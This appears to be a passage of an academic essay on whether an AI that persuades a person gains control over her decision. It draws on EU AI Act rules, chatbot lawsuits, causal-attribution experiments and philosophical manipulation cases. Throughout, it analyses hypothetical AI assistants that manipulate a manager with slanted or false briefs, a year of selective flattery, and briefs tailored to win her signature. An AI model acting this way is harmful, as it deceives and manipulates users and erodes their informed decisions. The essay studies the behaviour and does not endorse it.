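American courts usually decide negligence cases of this kind by asking whether the intervening act was foreseeable. In *Derdiarian v Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed into a road excavation and injured a worker. New York's highest court held that the jury could find the contractor liable, because a car entering a poorly protected site was just the kind of event that the contractor should have guarded against. (The contrast with *Kennedy* is partly one between civil and criminal law, since English negligence law also takes account of what was foreseeable.)

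The two approaches differ most when an AI is good at persuading people. Suppose the developer had tested the slanted brief and knew that it raised the signing rate from 20 to 90 per cent. If the manager was informed, her signature would break the chain under Hart and Honoré's principle. Under the foreseeability test it probably wouldn't, because the developer expected her to sign. A more reliable slant would weaken the developer's defence further.

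Foreseeability is therefore close to Feinberg's view of causation and has the same limitation as a test of control. The engineer could foresee the effect of his honest report just as well as the developer could foresee the effect of his own act. Negligence law instead distinguishes the engineer from the developer because the engineer was not careless in writing the report and so committed no wrong.

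### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, doesn't decide who must pay for harm that has already happened. It bans certain ways of influencing people, if all of these conditions hold:

- An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
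- It thereby causes her to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The condition about what the person would otherwise have decided tests whether her choice depended on the AI. In the contract case, it concerns the brief's effect on the manager's decision, and 70 managers in 100 do decide differently because of the slant. The simple argument for the manager's control relied instead on her decision's effect on the installation. That effect matters under the Act only because of the condition about harm, where it counts against the AI's provider. If the equipment is dangerous, harm is likelier the more surely a signature leads to installation. A provider therefore doesn't help its case by pointing out that the manager could have refused, or that nobody would have installed the equipment without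 her signature.

The Act's wording also implies, as Feinberg assumed, that one can *cause* a person to take a decision. It doesn't treat the decision as the start of a new causal chain.

Judging whether someone would "not otherwise have taken" a decision requires a comparison. The natural one is with the same system without the banned technique, which here means a plain brief rather than no brief. It would be hard to prove that one particular manager would have refused after a plain brief. But the Act also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, and a company or regulator could show that by randomly giving some managers the plain brief and others the brief that uses the technique.

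The condition about informed decisions separates the slanted brief from the engineer's report, which helps the manager make an informed decision. The condition probably also excludes the AI that chose an easy trial, as long as the manager knew how easy the trial was.

The European Commission explains in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. It may have learned manipulative techniques from many examples in its training data, or because they earned it higher ratings from human reviewers. These histories are close to those of the brochure-trained and the sales-trained assistant. The difference between the two affects whether the AI itself can gain control, but it matters much less under the Act, where a harmful effect can be enough. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion,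 which is transparent and respects the person's ability to decide for herself.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

A central question in the American lawsuits over chatbots is whether a user's own decision relieves the company of liability when its system influenced that decision. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking the causal chain. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, or wrongfully caused a state of mind in which the person couldn't control their actions. Families who sue therefore tend to argue that the death was a foreseeable result of how the company designed its product.

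A mother brought *Garcia v Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The mother could therefore argue that the app should have checked its users' ages without proving that any particular message changed her son's mind, because that claim is about the company's own conduct. She would still have to connect the missing check with his death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, which left the causal question undecided.

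In *Raine v OpenAI*, parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. They alleged that his death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed the harm at least in part to the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorised and unforeseeable uses. This defence relies on both a later act by someone else and the test of foreseeability. The litigation was ongoing when *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) discussed it in March 2026.

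Both boys were minors, so the rule in *Kennedy*, which concerns informed and responsible adults, would not clearly have protected the companies even in England. In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. Most of their cases concern adults, which makes those cases harder for the plaintiffs in this respect. If a court accepts that the chatbot itself damaged a user's judgement, it could reason as the House of Lords did in *Corr*. If it doesn't, the user's decision looks more like the one in *Kennedy*.

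In December 2025 the estate of a woman whose son had killed her also sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusions about her. The woman had made no decision that could break the causal chain, so respect for her autonomy is no reason to excuse the company. Her son's act might still break it, depending on whether he could make a free and informed choice and whether OpenAI could have foreseen what he did.

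### Manipulators in ordinary judgement

Hart and Honoré thought that legal judgements of causation rest largely on common sense. Experiments partly support this view. In the research that Carro and Lagnado review, people tend to pick free and deliberate human actions, rather than natural events, as the causes of an outcome. They also rate intended and foreseeable actions as more causal than unintended ones.

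But people judge someone differently if another person has manipulated him. In five studies reported in *Manipulating Morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015), participants read about a person who did something wrong in circumstances that someone else had created. They blamed him less if the other person had intended the wrong to happen, but only if what he did matched that intention precisely. Phillips and Shaw found that the effect came from participants' impression that the other person was controlling him.

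This differs from the Supreme Court's position in Field's case, where the supplier's intention had no bearing on causation. Lord Leggatt would presumably say that the participants were mistaken. But it is sensible to take intentions into account, because someone who wants a particular result may try again if the first attempt fails, just as the sales-trained assistant would try another way to win signatures. The result then depends less on how the influenced person responds to any one attempt.

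In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Murray and Lombrozo report seven experiments that separate the features of manipulation. Participants again held a manipulated person less responsible, and the reduction was largest when the manipulator bypassed that person's mental states. Murray and Lombrozo's counterfactual explanation is that the result no longer depends on the person in the usual way if the manipulator can get it regardless of what she thinks. By that standard, the slanted brief should reduce the manager's responsibility only moderately, because it works through her beliefs and one manager in ten still refuses.

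Both sets of experiments show how people judge a manipulated person, but neither was about AI systems. Philosophers who write about manipulation and free will disagree about whether such judgements are correct.

### An AI that gives the instruction

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments about AI, but only one of them involves an AI that acts through a person. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a theft from hundreds of bank accounts and rated how far each party had caused the losses, from 0 to 100. In four of the experiments, the AI hacked the accounts itself. In the other, which had 160 participants, the AI instructed a man called Henry Brown, and he did the hacking. The ratings can be compared with those from an experiment in which Brown instructed the AI:

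| Who gave the instruction | What the instruction was | Who hacked the accounts | Causal rating of the instructor | Causal rating of the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Hack the accounts | AI | 82 | 62 |
| Brown | Make money quickly | AI | 51 | 80 |
| AI | Hack the accounts | Brown | 56 | 84 |
| AI | Make money quickly | Brown | 27 | 93 |

When the AI told Brown to hack the accounts, participants saw him as the main cause, as Hart and Honoré's principle predicts. But they still gave the AI 56 points out of 100. Under a strict version of the principle, it would have received few or none, since nothing in the story suggests that Brown was forced or deceived. When the AI told him only to make money and he thought of the hacking himself, its rating fell to 27. So people seem to apply the principle by degrees, attributing less of the result to whoever prompted a person when that person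 contributed more of the plan.

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the AI's contribution and without Brown's. When the AI's instruction was explicit, both estimates were about 30 out of 100, so on average participants thought the losses depended equally on the two. Yet they rated Brown's causal contribution 28 points higher than the AI's. People evidently don't judge causation by counterfactual dependence alone, so knowing that an outcome depends on both the manager and the AI isn't enough to predict which of them people would call its cause.

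When Brown told the AI to hack the accounts, participants still saw him as the main cause, even though the AI acted last. In earlier research with two human beings, people usually saw the one who carried out the act as the greater cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous than human beings. A person who follows an instruction could have refused it, whereas an AI that follows one seems more like a tool.

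The story leaves out most of what makes the contract case difficult, because the AI doesn't argue, mislead anyone or select evidence. Brown is therefore closer to the drug user in *Kennedy* than to the nurse with the syringe. If the AI had told him that the bank had authorised the hacking as a security test, his rating would probably have been lower and the AI's higher, but none of these experiments tested this.

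Carro and Lagnado relate their results to the psychologist Mark Alicke's three kinds of control: choosing one's behaviour freely, having a strong causal effect on the outcome, and wanting and foreseeing that outcome. The manager who doesn't know about a fault has the first two kinds of control over the installation of faulty equipment, but not the third. The experiments didn't ask participants about control directly, so they can't show whether people weigh the three kinds in this way.

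In another experiment, a malicious user told an AI to hack the accounts. The developer had released the AI after learning from security tests that it could help attack banks. Participants gave the user 86 points, the developer 78 and the AI 54, and the difference between the user and the developer was not quite statistically significant. The AI did the hacking, so the experiment didn't test how people would compare a developer with a user influenced by the developer's AI. But it suggests that a jury in a chatbot case may be willing to treat a company as a cause, even though the company acted long before the harm.

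### An AI that works alongside a person

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied a situation in which the AI doesn't influence the person at all. In four studies with 1,801 participants altogether, a team of two at a bank makes a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some of the applicants. The team consists either of two people or of a person and an AI, and nothing in the story indicates which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 placed all of it on one particular human member. Some imagined themselves as that person, while others judged somebody else:

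| Study | Whom participants judged | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Responsibility with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious error | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, the person received 7 to 13 points more responsibility if the teammate was an AI. (The paper gives both 64.6 and 65.6 for the serious error, but the lower figure fits its estimate of the average effect.) But in the first study, people who imagined working with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

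Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect arises because people see an AI as having less freedom to choose its actions. In their second study, participants rated the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, and a mediation analysis attributed 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility to this perception. But the researchers randomised the teammate, not participants' views of its autonomy, so this estimate depends on the same kind of untestable assumption as the estimate of the effect that passes through the manager's decision. Participants also assigned responsibility before they rated autonomy, so some may have rated the human teammate as more autonomous to justify their earlier answer.

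All four studies used invented cases about bank loans, and none was preregistered. They measured responsibility rather than causation, on a scale where giving more to one party meant giving less to the other. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could have called both major causes.

It isn't clear whether the effect extends to an AI that advises a person. To find out, researchers could show all participants the same slanted brief and the same manager's signature, but tell half that a human consultant wrote the brief and half that an AI did. If participants held the manager more responsible when her adviser was an AI, the brief's actual influence couldn't explain the difference, because its words and their effect on her would be the same in both cases. Participants would be underestimating the AI's influence because it seemed to them to have no will of its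 own.

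## Whether the history of a choice affects control over it

A person can know everything relevant to a decision and still have reason to complain about how she came to make it. Suppose the assistant writes to the manager every week for a year. It praises her whenever she takes an interest in modern design and ignores her questions about repair costs. She used to compare repair costs before anything else, but by the end of the year she hardly considers them. The assistant then sends her a plain and complete brief on the supplier. She reads that the machines have a modern design and cost a lot to repair, and she signs.

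Nobody deceived or pressured her about this contract, so her signature would probably count as her own under the legal tests for an informed decision. If she lacks control over the choice to sign, it must be because of that choice's history.

Philosophers have discussed such histories for decades, but usually to decide whether anyone could be morally responsible if determinism were true. Under determinism, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people could still be responsible, and incompatibilists disagree. The debate is also about control. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2014) defines free will as the strongest kind of control over one's conduct that moral responsibility requires. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) points out that the victims in these debates usually know what they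 are doing. If they aren't responsible, the explanation is therefore a lack of control, not ignorance.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He isn't acting on an irresistible desire or out of character, he approves of the desire that moves him, and he responds to reasons in a stable and sane way. He is also generally able to adjust his behaviour to moral reasons. Pereboom took these conditions from leading compatibilist theories, so a compatibilist who accepts them should call Plum responsible. The versions differ in how Plum came to reason as he does:

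- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists intervene in his brain and make his reasoning selfish enough to end in the killing.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him directly afterwards.
- **Case 3:** The strict training of his home and community gave him the same character before he was old enough to resist it.
- **Case 4:** He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world and ended up with the same character.

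The argument then runs as follows:

1. In Case 1, Plum isn't responsible for the killing.
2. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility.
3. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.
4. The best explanation is that causes beyond his control determined his decision in all four cases.
5. So nobody whose decisions have such causes is responsible for them.

Pereboom defends the second premise case by case. The programming in Case 2 happens earlier than the intervention in Case 1, but he thinks the delay makes no difference. The training in Case 3 is a less strange cause than programming, but Plum had no more say in it. Case 4 differs from Case 3 only in that determinism applies to everything, not just to Plum's upbringing.

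Case 1 has attracted the most criticism. In Pereboom's 2001 version, the neuroscientists produce every one of Plum's mental states, moment by moment. In *The Soft-line Solution*, Demetriou objected, as did others, that this Plum hardly acts at all. In a more recent version, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, and he does the rest. In *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, Matheson (2015) thinks Pereboom weakened his argument more than he needed to in response to Demetriou.

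Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, also objects to Case 1. He argues that a directly manipulated Plum doesn't even act intentionally, because the causal route to the killing runs through another agent in the wrong way. If he is right, we can learn little about the manager from Case 1, because the assistant only shows her sentences, and her own reasoning about them leads her to sign.

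### Values implanted overnight

Alfred Mele's cases are closer to the year of briefs, because the manipulators change what a person values and then leave her to decide. Chuck enjoys killing. When he was younger, he had some reservations about cruelty, and he freely set out to get rid of them. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over, she finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him.

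Chuck and Sally have similar values and reasoning abilities when they kill, but many people judge that only Chuck is responsible. If that judgment is right, control over a choice depends partly on how the chooser acquired her values.

Murder may distort such judgements, so a milder case is useful. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) describes Beth, a student with hobbies and friends. Her professor wants her to do nothing but study. When he fails to persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her work. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the two options and stays at home. Like the manager's decision, hers is reasonable by standards that somebody else has altered.

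None of this requires determinism. De Marco and Cyr adapt one of Mele's cases in which chance plays a part. Manipulators change Paru as they changed Sally, but until the last moment she could kill one neighbour, kill his twin brother or fall unconscious. She still doesn't seem responsible for the killing. One manager in ten still refuses after reading the slanted brief, but Paru's case suggests that having an open alternative isn't enough for control if someone else has changed what the person finds attractive.

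### The premise that matters for an AI's influence

Pereboom's argument needs both of his premises. The complaint that the assistant took away the manager's control needs only the first, applied to her, which is that a choice produced by someone else's covert design isn't under the chooser's control. The complaint is incompatible with the second premise. If covert design were no different from an ordinary upbringing, a manager who came to like modern design by reading trade magazines would have no more control than one whose assistant cultivated the taste. Pereboom accepts this kind of conclusion because he doubts that anyone has such control. But on his view the assistant couldn't have taken control away from the manager, because she already lacked it.

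Kearns uses the same tension against manipulation arguments in general. If the manipulation itself removes responsibility, manipulated people differ from everyone else, and the argument doesn't extend to determinism. If something else removes it, we should be able to find cases without a manipulator in which the person seems just as clearly not responsible. Kearns doesn't think the cases he considers are as clear.

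Pereboom replies that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that nobody designed had put him in the same state. This defends the argument about determinism but makes the premise about covert design less useful against an AI. If an accident would have removed Plum's control equally well, his lack of control doesn't show that the neuroscientists gained it.

### Frankfurt on the present structure of the will

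Harry Frankfurt rejects the first premise. He holds that a person acts freely if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. An addict who hates his craving fails this test when he gives in to it. Frankfurt holds that autonomy and freedom "do not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead a person to choose. On his view, the manager acts freely if she signs wholeheartedly, whether she learned her standards from her parents or her assistant.

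This has the advantage of not requiring people to have created themselves. We all got our first values from outside ourselves, and we don't usually think that leaves us without control.

Robert Kane bases his objection on *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose planners condition people from childhood to want only what they can have. The residents are satisfied with themselves and have the desires they want to have, so they are as free as anyone could be by Frankfurt's test. The community's founder calls it the freest place on Earth. Kane answers that the residents' purposes belong to the people who conditioned them.

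The objection is convincing because a skilled manipulator can produce the approval along with the desire. After a year of praise, the manager may like modern design and be proud of liking it. Asking her whether she endorses her new standards would therefore not reveal a problem, just as it wouldn't with Sally. Frankfurt's defenders can reply that parents shape their children's approval too, but this shows only that some outside influences leave control intact.

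### McKenna's hard line

McKenna divides compatibilist replies into two kinds. A soft-line reply accepts that the manipulated person isn't responsible but denies that ordinary people are in the same position. A hard-line reply denies that the manipulation removes responsibility. He recommends the hard line for most well-constructed cases because the incompatibilist can usually revise the case to get around a soft-line reply. If a theory requires a further condition for responsibility, the incompatibilist can imagine neuroscientists who make sure their victim meets it.

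McKenna's own reply takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order, starting with Case 4, where Plum has an ordinary upbringing and can feel remorse, pride and resentment like anyone else. McKenna argues that an open-minded person who hasn't taken a side on determinism should find it unclear whether this Plum lacks responsibility. Since Pereboom insists that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it should also be unclear in Case 1. McKenna thinks this reasonable doubt is enough to block Pereboom's argument, though he doesn't claim to have shown that the manipulated Plum is responsible.

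Pereboom answers that an open-minded person should be ready to learn from clearer examples. She may start out undecided about Case 4, but seeing hidden causes at work in Case 1 should change her mind. McKenna agrees that Case 1 should make her somewhat less confident that Plum is responsible, but he thinks real-life examples count in favor of responsibility. He describes Ann, whose parent died slowly during her early childhood while undergoing the still barbaric chemotherapy of the time. The experience taught her not to waste life. Ann had no choice about this lesson, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits that having to deny that people like Ann are free and responsible counts against his view.

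Ann's case is good evidence that unchosen values can be a person's own. It is weaker evidence about covert design, because nobody arranged the illness to shape her, as McKenna himself notes. If a relative had faked it for that purpose, we would probably react differently, but it is hard to tell whether we would be changing our minds about Ann's control or only condemning the relative.

The hard line also has less demanding versions. In a 2004 paper, McKenna suggested that people like Sally are fully responsible for what they do after the manipulation but not for the characters they act from. Montminy and Tinney, whom De Marco and Cyr quote, argue that the manipulated Plum is less blameworthy because he would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations. This view fits the original contract case, since the slant makes refusals much rarer. But the engineer's honest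 report also makes refusals much rarer, so on this view it would reduce the manager's responsibility just as much.

### Fischer and Ravizza on ownership

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), distinguish two kinds of control with the example of a car that has a second set of controls for the instructor. The learner steers to the right. Had she tried to go left, the instructor would have taken over and steered right anyway. She lacks "regulative control", because she couldn't have made the car go left, but she does guide it to the right. They call this "guidance control" and consider it sufficient for responsibility. It has two conditions:

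- **Responsiveness to reasons.** The process behind the action recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones, and in at least one possible situation it would lead the person to act differently because of a good reason to do so.
- **Ownership.** The process is the person's own, because she has taken responsibility for it. She sees her choices as having effects in the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and bases this view of herself on evidence.

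Ownership makes control depend partly on history, because a person takes responsibility for her ways of deciding over time, usually as she grows up. Fischer takes a soft line on Case 1, arguing that Plum isn't responsible because he doesn't own the process that the neuroscientists set off. He takes a hard line on Case 2, where he thinks Plum can be responsible because the design ended before Plum's life began and Plum could then make his way of reasoning his own.

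Pereboom objects that neuroscientists could implant the sense of ownership too. Fischer and Ravizza meant their evidence requirement to exclude this, since an implanted belief about oneself doesn't rest on evidence in the right way. The requirement may exclude beliefs that neuroscientists implant overnight, but it is less effective at excluding beliefs produced by flattery. Over the year, the manager makes real decisions, sees their results and receives praise for them. This gives her evidence that she is the sort of person who judges suppliers by their design, even though the assistant chose most of that evidence.

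The verdict also depends on what counts as the same decision-making process. If the manager still uses the ordinary deliberation that she made her own long ago, she has guidance control of the signature. If the year of flattery replaced it with a new way of deciding, she may not have made the new one her own. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for telling when two decisions come from the same process. They rely on our judgement of clear cases, and the manager's case isn't clear.

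### Bypassing and the role of the manipulator

More recent replies mostly disagree about why manipulation in particular removes or reduces responsibility. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024), De Marco and Cyr divide them into two families. On bypassing views, Sally is not responsible because her values changed greatly, in a way that bypassed her capacities to assess them and keep or reject them. On manipulator-focused views, she is not responsible, or is less responsible, because of how her action is related to another agent's will.

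Bypassing views and manipulator-focused views each have trouble with a different case. In the first, Natalie is as sweet as Sally, but a freak electromagnetic storm gives her murderous values while she sleeps. Bypassing views treat her like Sally, but manipulator-focused views can't, because no one manipulated her. In the second, a goddess called Diana designs a fertilised egg so that the person who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act 30 years later. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible for the act, or is less responsible than someone with an ordinary origin would be. Bypassing views can't explain why, because he had no capacities to bypass when Diana designed the egg.

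Gideon Yaffe's manipulator-focused view fits the case of a year of briefs better than most views do, because he had slow, realistic manipulation in mind. He observes that a manipulator keeps track of the victim and puts her back on course if she strays, whereas bad luck doesn't, so the manipulated person has fewer lives open to her. An assistant that answered each question about repair costs with extra praise for modern design would be tracking the manager in this sense.

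De Marco and Cyr point out that readiness to intervene can't be enough. In a well-known type of case that Frankfurt devised, a neuroscientist stands ready to make a man choose something, but the man chooses it for his own reasons, and many people still hold him responsible. Continued monitoring doesn't seem necessary either, because Sally's position wouldn't improve if the psychologists died straight after the operation. Likewise, if the company switched off the flattering assistant the night before the manager signed, her choice the next day would be the same.

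Robyn Repko Waller looks instead at what the manipulator intends. On her view, a person deserves less blame for an action if another agent effectively intends the person to do it and intervenes to bring it about, and if that intention doesn't result from something the person intentionally did. But these conditions also cover a friend who successfully suggests a snack. In the contract case, they cover the engineer if he wrote his honest report to get the signature.

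Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias use causal models like those applied to the contract case. They look for the "causal source" of an action, the earlier variable that predicts it across the widest range of interventions and changes in the background. Diana's decision predicts Ernie's act better than his own decision does, because she allowed for everything that might have distracted him afterwards. In the original contract case, the manager's signature predicts the installation better than the brief does. Setting the signature changes the chance of installation by 0.85, averaged over the two briefs, and setting the brief changes it by 0.75. The result could change if the assistant corrected setbacks. If the works team mislaid the order and the assistant noticed and reminded them, its aim would predict the installation better than her signature does.

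A manipulator who succeeds by luck is a problem for this proposal. De Marco and Cyr imagine a beginner in neurosurgery who tries to turn sweet-natured Nelida into a killer and succeeds by chance. When he repeats the operation on others, most of them die and one becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Nelida's decision predicts her act far better than the surgeon's does, so by Deery and Nahmias's test she is the source of the killing. Yet she seems no more responsible than Sally. De Marco and Cyr think these cases favour bypassing views, though they concede that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. They also doubt that experiments on how people judge manipulated agents settle the matter.

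### Three versions of the contract case

These philosophers' accounts can be applied to three versions of the case, though none was written about AI briefs. In the first, the brief truthfully reports that the supplier delivers quickly but leaves out its high repair costs. In the second, the brief falsely states that repairs are cheap. In the third, a complete and accurate brief follows the year of flattery.

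| Account | One selective fact | A false statement | A year of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | In control | In control | In control if she is wholeheartedly behind her new standards |
| McKenna | In control | In control | Not clearly out of control, though perhaps not responsible for the standards |
| Fischer and Ravizza | In control | In control | In control only if her way of deciding is still her own |
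| Bypassing views | In control | In control | Not in control if the change was large and escaped her assessment |
| Yaffe | In control | In control | Less in control if the assistant tracked her and corrected her |

The accounts agree about the selective fact and the false statement because neither changes how the manager weighs reasons. She still compares repair costs, but with a missing or incorrect figure. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer reads too low can steer as well as ever but can't keep to the speed limit. If the manager chooses an expensive contract, her excuse is that she didn't know. The accounts therefore don't explain what is wrong with lying to her, and a company that relied on them alone would miss the most common complaint about a slanted brief.

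Frankfurt's view and bypassing views differ on the year of flattery, where she has all the facts but different standards. For Frankfurt, whether she has control depends on her present state of mind. She would lack control if she felt drawn to the modern machines and wished that she didn't, whatever had caused the feeling. On bypassing views, her control depends on how the feeling arose and how much it changed her.

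The size of the change matters because small influences of this kind are common. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. Once a day, a manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him an urge to eat. He can always resist it, but he gives in about one time in twenty, which comes to about nine snacks over the six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for them depends on whether the urges came from the manipulator or arose normally. One flattering brief is like one of Carl's urges. A year of such briefs might leave the manager more like Beth, though no account determines exactly when that would happen.

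A gradual change in someone's standards need not be bad. Suppose the manager had come to prefer modern machines because they caused fewer accidents on site. If they had started to cause more, she would have gone back to her old standards. The assistant's praise, however, would have continued regardless of how the machines performed. Bypassing views can use this difference, because the accidents would have given her evidence for assessing the machines, while the praise steered her away from assessing them.

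On Pereboom's view, if causes beyond the manager's control determined her signature, she lacked the control that responsibility requires in all three versions, and also after the engineer's honest report.

### Losing control and passing it on

Even if the year of flattery took away the manager's control, the assistant might not have gained it, just as ice doesn't gain control of a car that skids. A brain lesion could leave her equally unable to give repair costs their proper weight, and Natalie's storm is the same kind of case. De Marco's *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* defends bypassing views against the objection that they mishandle such natural causes. On those views, a person can lose responsibility without being manipulated by anyone.

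The two questions can also have different answers when a manipulator has an aim. In one of De Marco and Cyr's variations, the psychologists want Sally to kill George, but they do their work badly and she kills another neighbour, Henry. She seems no more responsible for Henry's death than for George's in the original story, yet the psychologists didn't get what they wanted. Similarly, the assistant might spend a year teaching the manager to admire modern design so that she will choose its favoured supplier, but she might then sign with a rival whose machines look even more modern. Her standards would have changed in the same way as before, but the assistant would have failed to determine which supplier she chose.

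To find out whether the assistant has control, we have to vary its aim and see whether the outcome follows. Suppose that two assistants each spend a year flattering 100 managers, and that 90 of them then sign with the more modern of two suppliers:

| Assistant | Managers won when it favours the modern supplier | Managers won when it favours the other supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Can cultivate either taste | 90 | 90 |
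| Always cultivates a taste for modern design | 90 | 10 |

If both assistants favour the modern supplier, the managers have identical histories and suffer the same loss. But only the assistant that can cultivate either taste controls which supplier its manager chooses. The other is closer to the lucky surgeon, because its methods happened to suit its aim. An investigator who examined only the managers couldn't tell the two assistants apart.

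An AI can also gain some control without the manager losing any. De Marco and Cyr mention arguments by Alex Kaiserman and Carolina Sartorio that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. They also discuss Hannah Tierney and David Glick's example of a mob boss who orders a murder and a hitman who decides when and how to carry it out. The boss's decision is the more stable cause of the death, and the hitman's is the better guide to its details. An assistant that honestly drew up a shortlist of three sound suppliers could similarly control which ones the manager considered, while she controlled whether she bought from any of them.

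Someone can also gain control over a person's choices after an accident has removed that person's own control. If a salesman learned about the manager's lesion and offered her only machines with high repair costs, he would gain influence over her purchases without having caused her condition. An AI could likewise exploit a weakness caused by another system's flattery. Switching off the flattering assistant would end its own influence over later contracts, but the manager would still judge suppliers by the standards she learned from it.

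## Whether the outcome follows the person's values or the AI's aim

To tell which of the two flattering assistants controlled its managers' purchases, we changed the supplier each assistant favoured and checked whether the managers' choices changed too. We can measure a manager's own control in the same way, by changing what she *wants* and checking whether the outcome changes. This goes one step further back than the dependence test, which changes her decision regardless of where it came from.

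### Dependence on values in the contract case

Suppose that, before reading anything, managers are equally likely to favour the supplier (V=1) or not to favour it (V=0). What a manager wants affects the installation only through her signature:

| Brief | Signs if she favours the supplier | Signs if she doesn't | Installation if she favours the supplier | Installation if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
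| Plain | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Slanted | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.955 | 0.865 |

These figures are invented for illustration. They average to the signing rates used so far, 0.2 after the plain brief and 0.9 after the slanted one.

The outcome's dependence on her values is the difference between the last two columns:

- After the plain brief: 0.32 − 0 = 0.32
- After the slanted brief: 0.955 − 0.865 = 0.09

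The slant raises the outcome's dependence on her signature from 0.8 to 0.9, while making the outcome depend much less on what she wanted.

Now suppose the AI writes a slanted brief if it wants the equipment installed and a plain one if it doesn't. Changing its aim moves the chance of installation from 0.16 to 0.91, so the outcome's dependence on the AI's aim is 0.75. For a fair comparison with the manager's values, we should let the brief vary in both calculations. If the AI has each aim half the time, the outcome's dependence on her values averages about 0.2, which is still less than a third of its dependence on the AI's aim. The AI's aim matters more for managers who don't want the supplier, changing their chance of installation by 0.865, compared with 0.635 for those who do.

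After the plain brief, 66 managers in 100 get the result they wanted. After the slanted brief, between 54 and 55 do, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Shepherd's measure misses this drop because it starts from the manager's intention after she has read the brief. Dependence on values starts from what she wanted before reading it, so it can capture how the slant changed her intention.

### Which values and which facts to vary

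The result depends on how far we change her values. Suppose we compare a manager who favours the supplier with one who has fallen out with it and would refuse no matter what she read. The difference between them is then 0.32 after the plain brief and 0.855 after the slanted one (0.955 − 0.1), so the slant seems to increase the manager's control. To support a claim about ordinary managers, we should therefore use values that ordinary managers hold, in realistic proportions, and choose them before seeing the results.

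The engineer's honest report causes a more serious difficulty, because it also leads 90 managers in 100 to sign. The two kinds of manager are equally common, so an average signing rate of 0.9 means their rates can differ by at most 0.2, and the outcome's dependence on their values is at most 0.18. By this calculation, the honest report reduces the manager's control too.

The calculation goes wrong because it considers only one supplier. Suppose some managers care only about repair costs and others only about quick delivery. After an honest report, each manager signs if the supplier does well on what she cares about. If the supplier does well on both, everyone signs whatever their values, because the contract suits them all. If it does well on only one, who signs depends on their values. After a slanted brief that praises the supplier on both regardless of the facts, everyone signs in every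 case. The honest report and the slanted brief lead to the same decisions only when the supplier does well on both, so the test has to vary the facts as well as the values.

The test also has to let the AI respond to a change in the person's values. Suppose an assistant can tell which managers would sign after reading a plain brief. It sends those managers a plain brief and everyone else a slanted one. Twenty managers in every 100 read a plain brief and sign, and nothing has misled them. But if one of them had not favoured the supplier, the assistant would have sent her the slanted brief, and she would probably have signed anyway. If we hold the brief fixed, favouring the supplier seems to raise the chance of installation by 0.32. If we let the assistant choose the brief again after each change, favouring the supplier raises the chance by only 0.01, from 0.865 to 0.875.

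### Control as steering, and the exemption for sincere reasons

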